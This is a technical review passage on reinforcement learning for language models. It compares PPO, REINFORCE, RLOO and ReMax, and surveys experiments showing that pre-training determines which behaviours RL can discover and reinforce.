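In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) suspected that Choshen and colleagues' test had left too little to learn during reinforcement learning, because it used the same collection of translations as pre-training. Kiegeland and Kreutzer therefore pre-trained one model on translated talks and another on WMT15, a general translation dataset. They then trained both on the talks by reinforcement learning, with BLEU as the reward.

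The comparison includes minimum risk training, which samples several translations of each sentence (five here) and shifts probability towards the better ones. Choshen and colleagues had proved that the usual version of this method doesn't exactly maximise expected reward, though it often works well in practice. The table gives BLEU scores with a beam size of five.

| Training on the talks | Pre-trained on talks | Pre-trained on WMT15 |
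|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient with average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on references | – | 29.38 |

The model already trained on the domain gained at most about half a point. The other gained up to 4.5 points from policy gradient with a baseline and slightly less random sampling, and 6.7 from minimum risk training. These are about half and three-quarters of the gain from supervised fine-tuning, although the model received only scores, not reference translations.

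Constant rewards produced no such gain. At the usual learning rate, they made the WMT15 model's translations worse, and at a rate ten times lower, they gave an average improvement of only 0.09. Yet they sharpened the distribution more than BLEU rewards did, raising the average probability of the top token by 115% compared with 89%, so peakiness can't explain the gains in the new domain. Constant rewards also lowered the average probability of the reference words by 0.12, whereas BLEU rewards raised it by about 0.10.

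The experiment answers the more serious worry by showing that when a model has something to learn, policy gradient responds to the content of the reward, and a baseline helps learning instead of preventing it. It doesn't settle why Choshen and colleagues found a gain from constant rewards, since Kiegeland and Kreutzer found almost none even in the familiar domain.

Both groups agree that the starting model matters. Kiegeland and Kreutzer write that all their methods would fail if training started from scratch, because a random model would never sample a translation with a reward above zero. Their WMT15 model was weak on the talks, but it was already a working German–English translator.

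### PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO on chat and summarization models

By 2024, PPO was the standard RLHF algorithm, and its value estimate and clipping were meant to control noisy, unstable updates. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the failures that gave REINFORCE its poor reputation in text generation came from random or weak starting models. They tested this on summarizing Reddit posts and replying in dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, using reward models trained on human preferences. They started from supervised fine-tuned versions of Pythia-6.9B for both tasks and Llama-7B for dialogue only.

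Ahmadian and colleagues first varied λ, a setting that controls how far PPO relies on its value estimate. At λ = 0, a token's credit depends only on how much the estimate changes at that token. At λ = 1, the credit is the reward the rest of the response receives, minus the estimate at that point. A low λ reduces noise but passes on any errors in the estimate. They tried 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 with Llama, and each increase in λ gave a higher reward. Since the noisiest setting worked best, they concluded that noise was not the main problem.

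PPO compares the probability of each sampled token under the current model with its probability under the model that generated it. When this ratio moves too far from 1 in the direction that the credit favours, clipping removes the incentive to move it further. In these experiments, clipping was active less than 5% of the time on average. Turning clipping off, and then also removing the ratio, did no harm and may have helped slightly.

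GPT-4 judged the full comparison. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the one in the dataset. RLOO compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with value estimate | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
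| REINFORCE with moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

REINFORCE does slightly better than the version with a value estimate for each token, which supports treating the whole response as one action. Both beat PPO in every comparison. The 32-point gap between PPO and four-response RLOO on Llama dialogue probably overstates PPO's disadvantage, though. The PPO model's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO, and a judge asked which reply is more helpful is unlikely to favour such short ones. Ahmadian and colleagues tried just two learning rates for PPO, so better settings might have produced longer replies. The smaller gaps in summarization probably give a better estimate of PPO's disadvantage.

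### ReMax and the need for a baseline

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about PPO in *ReMax*, but found that plain REINFORCE was not good enough. They point out that PPO's value model is most useful when the environment is random or when trying out a complete sequence of actions is slow. Neither is true of RLHF, where a response takes seconds to generate and score. The value model also accounts for about 46% of the memory needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

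Li and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small pre-trained model, using REINFORCE with no baseline, and found that the gradients were large and the reward stayed poor. They trace this mainly to differences between prompts. In one batch of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reward model's scores ranged from −14.25 to 7.25. If a typical answer to one prompt scores −11, REINFORCE without a baseline lowers the probability of even a good answer that scores −10, which adds a lot of noise.

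ReMax fixes this problem with one extra response per prompt. The model writes this greedy response by always taking the most likely token, and its score is the baseline. If the greedy response scores −11, a sampled response that scores −10 gets a weight of +1. The method needs no value model, and the baseline changes with both the prompt and the current language model.

On Llama-2-7B, with a reward model trained on human preferences, ReMax reached a reward comparable to PPO's and trained about 1.6 times as fast on four GPUs. This result is more modest than the large margins in Ahmadian and colleagues' table, but both studies support the conclusion that a simple method can match PPO with less compute on this kind of task.

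Training OPT-1.3B without a baseline failed even though the model was already pre-trained, so a narrower distribution over tokens did not by itself keep the updates stable. The baseline may not need to be sophisticated, since Ahmadian and colleagues did well with a simple moving average of past rewards, which does not adjust to the prompt. But their best results came from RLOO, whose baseline does adjust.

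Li and colleagues also found that more training could undo the benefit. They trained a Mistral-7B chat model against an existing reward model on prompts from a public instruction dataset. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 92.78% to 94.78% with 20,000 prompts, but was only 92.80% with 40,000. They attribute the fall to over-optimization of the reward model and suggest that training needs some form of regularization.

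### Clipping and value models in longer training

How much clipping matters depends on how much the model changes between generating a response and being trained on it. *BAPO* (2025) describes clipping as a way to keep the model being trained close to the one that generated the samples. According to *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), PPO for language models often makes several passes over each batch, which moves the two models further apart.

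Ahmadian and colleagues took only two gradient steps per batch. At the first step, the model being trained is still identical to the one that generated the batch, so every probability ratio between them is 1 and clipping can't be active. They also used a low learning rate of one millionth, and the Pythia runs lasted 393 steps for dialogue and 600 for summarization. The 5% clipping figure therefore reflects mild training as well as the model's concentrated output distribution.

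Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested a longer run with verifiable rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 1,500 iterations of four gradient steps each, on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% on these problems. With PPO, the reward rose at first and then collapsed, even at λ = 1.

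Qi and colleagues attribute the collapse to PPO's limit on the relative change in a token's probability. With a clipping limit of 20%, a token at 0.1% can rise only to 0.12% before clipping removes the incentive to go further, while a token at 50% can rise to 60%. PPO therefore allows much larger absolute changes to common tokens than to rare ones. When Qi and colleagues limited the absolute change instead, training at λ = 1 became stable. This shows that a good starting model is not enough to make every policy-gradient method stable over a long run. Because the experiment compares two kinds of clipping, it doesn't show whether a run without clipping would also have collapsed.

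Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replaced clipping with a smooth penalty on large changes, so the size of updates was still limited. On reasoning tasks, their method matched clipping-based ones on benchmarks and kept training stable for longer. In alignment training, it made models less prone to earning reward with wordy answers.

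Newer work by Qi and colleagues complicates Ahmadian and colleagues' finding about λ. Setting λ to 0.99 again destabilised training, but Qi and colleagues traced the instability to errors in the value model. An ordinary value model can predict a reward of 3 when the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, and it learns partly from its own earlier predictions. Qi and colleagues restricted its predictions to the possible range and trained it on the final rewards that responses actually received. With these changes, training at λ = 0.99 was stable and fitted the problems faster than at λ = 1, although accuracy on a separate mathematics competition later declined.

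Another weakness of a fixed λ grows with response length. When PPO calculates credit for an early token, it multiplies the information from the final step by λ once for each token in between. At λ = 0.99, about 37% of that information remains after 100 tokens and only 0.004% after 1,000. The final recipe brings λ closer to 1 for longer responses, so the first token always receives about 8%. This kept more of the accuracy on the separate competition, and training was still faster than with λ = 1.

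Qi and colleagues then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. Their method, which sampled one response per prompt, beat a group-based method that sampled sixteen, when both used the same total number of responses. A value model can therefore be worth training. In the earlier chat experiment, λ = 1 may have worked best as much because PPO's value estimate was poor as because there was little noise to remove. But the two experiments also differ in reward, response length and base model, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

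### Other reasons for the success of simple algorithms

The failures from random starts are good evidence that reinforcement learning on text needs a model that already produces some worthwhile outputs. The success of REINFORCE against PPO is much weaker evidence about how narrow the search is, because none of the chat experiments varied how concentrated the starting model's outputs were while keeping the reward, baseline and update size the same.

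Small updates alone could account for much of the stability. A low learning rate and few steps per batch keep one noisy sample from moving the model far, even if the model spreads its probability over many outputs. The KL penalty also limits how far the model moves in total. A less concentrated model might also have trained stably under these conditions, though perhaps more slowly.

Changing the baseline made a large difference in two studies. In Ahmadian and colleagues' three comparisons, RLOO with four responses beat REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline by 6 to 9 percentage points, although it also used more responses per prompt. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiment on a new domain, adding an average-reward baseline almost doubled the gain from policy gradient.

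The rewards were also fairly easy to learn from. A reward model rarely gives two responses the same score, so training can raise the average reward by favouring the better responses among those the language model already writes, without having to find one particular text. In dialogue, Ahmadian and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on the preferred responses from the same dataset, then used the same prompts for reinforcement learning. The models were therefore very likely to produce acceptable replies from the start of reinforcement learning.

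Choshen and colleagues and Ahmadian and colleagues can therefore both be right. Choshen's group asked whether a specific better word could become the most probable one, while Ahmadian's measured the average quality of responses. In the simulated word choice with a starting average reward of 0.92, a model could raise its average to 1 just by moving all its probability onto the ten familiar tokens. Its average reward would improve steadily even if it never promoted the right token.

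### How concentration reduces noise and blocks discovery

A choice between two tokens shows how the same concentration can help and harm. Let one token have probability $p$ and the other $1-p$. If the choice has no effect on the reward, it only adds noise to training, and the variance of that noise is proportional to

$$p(1-p).$$

If the choice determines the reward, the average update towards the better token is proportional to the same quantity, the product of the two tokens' probabilities. Moving from an even split to a 99–1 split reduces this product from 0.25 to 0.0099, or about 25-fold. That reduces noise when the choice is irrelevant, such as between two equally good greetings. But when the choice matters and the better token has a probability of 1%, it shrinks the useful update by the same factor, and the model has to write about 100 responses to try the better token once.

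Pre-training therefore helps reinforcement learning most when the choices it settles are either correct or irrelevant to the reward, and when it leaves some uncertainty where the model can still learn from the reward.

Making the model sample more widely is only a partial remedy, because it brings back bad outputs along with good ones. Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested this by changing the temperature, which controls how random the samples are. In the familiar domain, a temperature of 1.2 moved more reference words out of the lowest ranks, as expected from Choshen and colleagues' argument, but BLEU was no better than with ordinary sampling. In the new domain, the higher temperature reduced the final score from 22.62 to 21.58, while a lower temperature of 0.8 raised it to 23.82. The weaker translation model learned more when its samples stayed closer to the outputs it already gave high probability,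 even though its most probable outputs were often wrong.

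## Controlled experiments that change what the model learned before reinforcement learning

The most direct test of whether pre-training makes the search possible is to change only the starting model. If one model improves with the same algorithm, reward and prompts while another doesn't, the difference must come from what the two had learned beforehand, or from chance if there are only a few runs.

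Comparing existing models is a weaker test because they differ in many ways. For example, Ahmadian and colleagues got better dialogue results from Llama than from Pythia with every method. But each reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the language model it scored, so changing the base model changed the reward too. Part of the gap probably existed before reinforcement learning began.

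Other researchers have built their own starting models by stopping pre-training early, changing the mix of training text, or fine-tuning a model to make a chosen response more or less likely. These experiments use verifiable rewards and mostly small models, so their relevance to RLHF varies by study.

### Reinforcement learning partway through pre-training

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics. They applied GRPO directly to each checkpoint saved during this training. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and a correctly formatted wrong answer could earn 0.1.

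Reinforcement learning helped surprisingly early. After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, the model solved about 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics questions, with eight worked examples in the prompt. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 18% without any examples. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning, at least when the fine-tuning data had only one solution per problem.

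These results fit the coverage argument. Bansal and colleagues sampled 32 responses per problem. At a success rate of 2%, there is a 48% chance that at least one of the 32 is correct, if all problems are equally hard. The checkpoint had also already been trained on about 800 million tokens of mathematics, if the mix of text stayed constant.

The 18% comes from a successful run. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, Bansal and colleagues report the runs that worked, but some others that differed only in their random seed failed to improve. In one failed run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, the reward on training problems rose almost exactly as in a successful run, but the reward on held-out problems reached only 10%, all from formatting. A lack of rewarded samples therefore probably didn't cause this failure. The model may instead have learned answers to particular training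 problems without learning a method that works on new ones.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, direct reinforcement learning improved the checkpoints less and never matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A 4-billion-parameter model pre-trained on the same text scored higher before and after reinforcement learning, but gained no more from it than the smaller model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pre-training made the gain much larger, and direct reinforcement learning then matched SFT. But the added text included about 1.1 billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, so this pre-training had much in common with training on demonstrations.

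Drawing more responses per problem did not make up for weak initial performance. In a separate test, drawing 5 responses per problem led to similar final accuracy as drawing 64 and used less computation. This was true even on problems that the model had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. A checkpoint's pass@k before further training predicted its pass@k afterwards well. That is partly inevitable, since a model that starts higher can finish higher without learning more. *TailSFT* (2026) uses pass@k at a large k as a practical measure of coverage, because the formal coverage profile depends on the true distribution of the training data, which is generally unknown.

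Early reinforcement learning may be a poor use of computation even when a model can learn from it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this question in chess, where they could train many models. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning written in chess moves, and applied GRPO to puzzles in which only a fully correct line of play earned a reward.

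Models with a lower pre-training loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more tokens improved faster. When the total budget was small, almost all of it was best used for pre-training. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model. They compared checkpoints pre-trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, and those with more pre-training reached higher scores and improved faster.

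There is less evidence from larger models. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports a short test on software-repair tasks with a model trained on an extra 100 billion tokens of selected text before fine-tuning. This model scored 2.0 percentage points higher than the ordinary version before reinforcement learning and 2.6 points higher after 20 GRPO steps. Twenty steps are too few to tell whether the extra text made reinforcement learning more effective.

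These experiments suggest that RLHF may be able to improve a model after much less pre-training than developers usually give it. The figure of 4 billion tokens would not apply to RLHF. A reward model's graded scores might let learning start earlier, but a model at that stage writes badly, and the reward model may not score its output sensibly.

### Making one response more or less likely

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed the probability of a single response, whereas stopping pre-training early changes everything a model knows. The response was a film quotation that begins "life is like a box of chocolates". They fine-tuned one version of each model to produce the quotation more often and another to avoid it, and left a third unmodified. During reinforcement learning, a response earned a reward only if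 it contained the exact quotation, and any extra text reduced the reward.

The table gives the probability of producing the quotation before and after reinforcement learning, estimated from 10,000 samples.

| Model | Made more likely | Unmodified | Made less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
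| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

Every model with a starting probability above 3% learned the quotation almost perfectly. None of the models that failed to produce it in 10,000 samples before training learned it, and their true starting probability was probably below 0.03%. Size alone did not help. The largest unmodified model, Qwen3-8B, never produced the quotation, while the smallest model learned it easily after fine-tuning raised its probability to 8%. Because the algorithm and reward stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the starting probability matters.

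Clay and colleagues then tried a more informative reward. If $D$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn a response into the quotation, and $n$ is the length of the longer of the two texts, the new reward is

$$1-\frac{D}{n}.$$

This raised the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the all-or-nothing reward. Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7%, and the models that had started at zero remained at zero.

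They repeated the experiment on one competition problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, so every solution lies on one of two lines. One line contains 67 pairs and the other 51, and both include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. An unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model found this answer in 3.9% of its attempts. Training on a right-or-wrong reward raised that to only 10.2%. The model reached 92.2% when a second language model awarded partial credit for five steps of the solution during training.

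Clay and colleagues had trained another version to avoid the correct answer, and it never produced that answer under either reward. With partial credit, its average reward still rose to about 0.6. A response earns that much by giving the wrong answer 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, or by completing all five steps with some other wrong answer. The model had probably relearned most of the solution but not how to finish it.

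Clay and colleagues conclude that sufficiently informative rewards can teach a model behaviour that it almost never produces. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the models that learned only when given partial credit already succeeded about once in 25 or once in 200 attempts, and no model that started with no successes ever reached the exact target.

The graded rewards in both tasks arrive once, after the response ends, and they help because they distinguish between different failures. This is encouraging for RLHF, where the reward model also gives a graded score at the end. But the person who designed the partial credit already knew the solution, while a reward model has to estimate quality from past comparisons. The study also trained and tested each model on one target at a time, so it doesn't show how learning one task affects another.

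The starting probability alone doesn't determine the result. Qwen2-7B rose from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quotation, while the mathematics model began at 3.9% and stalled near 10%.

### All-or-nothing learning in a puzzle world

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, looked for a measure that predicts which reinforcement learning runs will succeed. They trained small models, with 10.7 million parameters in the main experiments, on text games they generated themselves, so they could set exactly how often the training text showed the behaviour they wanted reinforcement learning to find.

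In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. In most games the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed key could mean either bad luck or a changed lock. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has, after $k$ failures, is

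$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.2^k}.$$

This probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes 44%, so the best strategy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

When the training text showed this switch often, the models learned to make it about as often as the scripted player in the text did. They chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Switching was a poor choice after one failure but a good one after two, and reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded leaving the room in time, changed the rates to 10% and 77%.

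Next, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made the switch rarer by adding games from another scripted player, which always waited for four failures. Among decisions made after two failures, the share that showed the switch ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000. The model learned to switch in 21 of 30 runs at 1 in 23, but in none of the 90 runs at 1 in 232 or rarer. Those failed runs cut the switch's small initial probability by a quarter to a half, because the key usually works and so earned most of the rewards.

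The test covered nine rules, each with its own obstacle and tools. Of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools on none of the rules in 138, on all nine in 53, and on only some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching to it on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails.

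Mathematical analyses that give every response its own logit leave out this kind of transfer. But the puzzle world makes transfer unusually easy because all its rules follow the same pattern. Different requests to an assistant have less in common, so a success on one may help less with another.

### Counting successful groups

GRPO can learn to use the hammer only from groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore calculated how many such groups each run could expect before training began. If a single attempt at problem $i$ switches and wins with probability $q_i$, each group contains $N$ attempts, and each problem appears $r$ times, the expected number of successful groups is

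$$\sum_i r\big(1-(1-q_i)^N\big).$$

The formula resembles the one for mixed groups but excludes successes with the familiar tool. Across 400 runs, the model had an even chance of learning the switch when the expected number of successful groups was about 35. The chance was about 10% when the expected number was 10 and about 90% when it was 80.

The number of successful groups explains why larger groups did worse with the same total number of attempts. Suppose that 5% of chests have changed and that an attempt on a changed chest has a 2% chance of switching and winning. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 4, a run includes about 1,280 changed chests and should produce about 99 successful groups. With groups of 256, it includes only about 20 changed chests. Nearly all of those groups succeed, but extra wins within a group add little, so the run has only about 20 useful groups. In the actual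 experiment, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

With a lower learning rate, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups, and with a strong KL penalty it needed about 50% more. Model size, from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, made no detectable difference. But the fitted formula failed to predict results for learning rates and model sizes outside the range used to fit it. The threshold of 35 is therefore specific to this puzzle world and to GRPO. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not test PPO or a learned reward model. They also considered a 7-billion-parameter model, but it could not play whole games reliably enough for reinforcement learning.

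### Why "rare" depends on the training budget

When $q$ is very small, the expected number of successful groups is close to the number of attempts multiplied by the average $q$. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should succeed about as many times in a million attempts as a response with a probability of 1 in 100 does in 10,000 attempts. Whether a response is too rare to learn therefore depends on how many samples the developer can draw.

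Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested this with the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, which no run had learned with the original number of attempts. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it, and the formula had predicted 15.1. A researcher who had seen only the original runs might have concluded that reinforcement learning could not discover the switch.

The same may be true of some failures in Clay and colleagues' experiment. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 10% by the end of training under the all-or-nothing reward, so it may have needed a longer run more than a different reward.

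How a developer uses the extra attempts also matters. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each, in groups of 256, raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10. Splitting a fixed budget across several fresh starts made success less likely. One long run learned the switch for 9 of 10 seeds, while eight short runs from the same base model learned it at least once for only 3 of 10. Restarting discards the progress a run makes before it visibly improves.

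A bigger budget can compensate for rarity only up to a point. For a switch ten times rarer still, even odds would take about 40 times the original budget by the formula, which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not try. No budget would be enough for a policy that picks tokens at random. Pre-training only has to make good responses common enough to turn up in a feasible number of samples.

### Changing the mixture of pre-training text

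The pre-training text affects which kind of successful answer a model learns to prefer, as well as whether it succeeds. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents mixed with up to three sets of worked problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 gave solutions as computer code in different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 gave them in ordinary language, so the researchers could tell from the format of an answer which set the model was drawing on. They then trained the models with PPO on grade-school problems, using a right-or-wrong reward.

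The models settled on one format, usually within the first pass through the problems, and most of the gain in accuracy came at the same time. This format was usually the one that had been most accurate at the start, even when it was not the most common. In one mixture, 62% of a model's initial answers used the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% used the TinyGSM format, but the model settled on TinyGSM.

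When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training, the starting proportions stayed similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. This time, however, the model settled on the more common format, OpenMathInstruct1, and ended with lower accuracy. This outcome resembles the coverage collapse that Huang and colleagues proved can happen under REINFORCE, though Zhao and colleagues did not test for that mechanism.

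The format that reinforcement learning favored also depended on model size. With all three datasets in the mixture, the smaller model ended up using TinyGSM code, while the larger one ended up using ordinary language. Ordinary language had started as the larger model's least common format and was less accurate than TinyGSM code, so neither starting proportions nor starting accuracy fully predicts which format reinforcement learning will favor.

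More of the right data helped, as it had for Bansal and colleagues. When Zhao and colleagues repeated TinyGSM one, two, four or eight times in pre-training, the model with the most repetitions had both the highest final accuracy and the largest gain. Training on grade-school problems also improved the larger models on 500 harder problems from MATH. A model pre-trained with all three sets gained 10.4 percentage points, from 33.4% to 43.8%, while one with only TinyGSM gained 4.8 points but doubled its score, from 4.8% to 9.6%.

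This experiment is closer to RLHF than most of the others, because it used PPO with a KL penalty and choosing a format is similar to choosing a style. With a stronger KL penalty, the model still produced some outputs in the less favoured format and was no less accurate. In RLHF, though, people may prefer a style for its own sake, so a reward model could give a format higher scores directly instead of through its effect on correctness.

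Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much relevant pre-training is enough. They trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems in which the same arithmetic could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pre-training included problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting but only two-operation problems in another. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems with up to 20 operations, split equally between the two settings.

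The models did not learn to solve longer problems in the second setting when it made up none or 0.1% of the pre-training data. When it made up 1%, they did, even for problems with 20 operations. This is a small proportion, but if it refers to tokens, it amounts to about 100 million of the 10 billion in the corpus.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the starting model fixed and varied the difficulty of the reinforcement learning problems. A model pre-trained on problems with 2 to 10 operations improved consistently on longer ones when it was then trained on problems with 11 to 14, which it could already solve occasionally. They call this range the model's "edge of competence". Problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce the same gains. Choosing easier problems thus has much the same effect as improving the starting model, because both make a sample more likely to earn a reward.

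They then divided a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and mid-training, which here meant more next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using 20% for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems of that length, but using 80% worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as the answer raised single-attempt accuracy on those longer problems by 4 to 5%.

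The exact 1% threshold is unlikely to apply to RLHF, where tasks don't divide into countable operations. The closest parallel may be an assistant that has to use a familiar skill, such as summarizing, in a language its pre-training hardly covered. By analogy with this experiment, a modest amount of simple text in that language could make a large difference.

### Knowing the parts without combining them

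Zhang and colleagues' models needed only simple examples in the new setting, but they had already practised long calculations in the other. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested models that knew the separate parts of a task but had never seen them combined.

The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 52817 gives 28175, and applying G to that gives 58175. Each test problem required two to four operations and included both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different sets of examples and then applied GRPO, rewarding only completely correct solutions. The table shows the average accuracy of a single attempt before and after GRPO.

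| Fine-tuning examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, plus 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, but the two Qwen models learned nothing from reinforcement learning. A hundred examples of combined operations were enough for them to start learning from it. Reinforcement learning therefore required the model to produce some complete solutions as well as know the separate operations.

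Gemma seems to be an exception. Before training, it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each, yet it reached 48% afterwards. Qu found that Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once. A model can therefore fail every test problem but still solve training problems often enough to start learning. The same count for the two Qwen models would strengthen this explanation. The 48% is also an average of three runs, which may have differed widely.

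Reinforcement learning also did not require a model to know each operation on its own. Models trained on F and 300 combinations could hardly perform G by itself, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning built on those. In this experiment, whether a model ever produced a full solution predicted learning better than its skill at the separate operations. This is useful for RLHF because developers can sample complete responses much more easily than they can list the skills behind a good one. But the experiment used strings with one correct result, which leave far less room for partial success than ordinary conversation does.

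### Human feedback and responses the model rarely tries

A reward model gives graded scores, so an RLHF run seldom lacks a learning signal altogether, but it can still lack a signal for the behavior people most want. Suppose people would much prefer an assistant to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, but the model does so only once in 10,000 responses. Almost every group of samples then contains only direct answers, and training reinforces the better ones. The average reward rises, but clarifying questions may become even rarer, as the hammer did in the failed puzzle runs. A few demonstrations of clarifying questions before reinforcement learning would probably help, as examples of combined operations helped Qu's models.

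Some RLHF research has varied the starting model, though mainly its size. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes Anthropic's 2022 experiments on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF lowered the smaller models' scores on standard language benchmarks, but it raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on nearly all of them. Coverage may partly explain this difference, but larger models differ in many other ways, and the benchmarks tested abilities that the human feedback did not directly target.

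## Comparisons of models before and after training: selection or new ability

Policy-gradient training reinforces responses that the model samples, so it has to begin with behaviour the model already shows at least occasionally. Many researchers make the stronger claim that pre-training supplies nearly all of a model's abilities, and that later training mostly changes how often the model uses them. This selection account is also called sharpening, because training raises the probability of good responses the starting model already produces without adding new ones.

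If reinforcement learning from human feedback selects among abilities a model already has, the model before and after this training should differ less than its behaviour suggests. The two versions should agree on most next tokens, and a suitable prompt should make the earlier version act much like the later one. The most disputed prediction is that the earlier version, given enough attempts, should also solve anything the later one can.

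### How few token choices alignment changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the next-token choices of Llama-2-7B with those of its chat version, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF. The chat model answered 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely token. At each position, Lin and colleagues gave the base model the same request and partial answer, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

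The tokens outside the base model's top three were mostly style or safety words, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Words that carried facts were mostly the base model's first choices. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and agreed more as it went on. Two other chat models, which had SFT but no RLHF, showed a similar pattern, so the result isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

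Two models can agree on most tokens and still differ greatly in which responses they are likely to produce. In this test, the base model was continuing text that the chat model had begun, not writing the whole answer itself. A 100-token answer would contain about eight tokens outside the base model's top three. If the base model gave each of those eight a probability of 5%, its chance of writing that exact answer would be at most about 1 in 26 billion. Its chance of answering well could be higher, since it may have many other ways to do so. A single token can also change the whole response, since a reply that opens with "Sorry" will usually be a refusal.

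### Bringing out assistant behaviour without training

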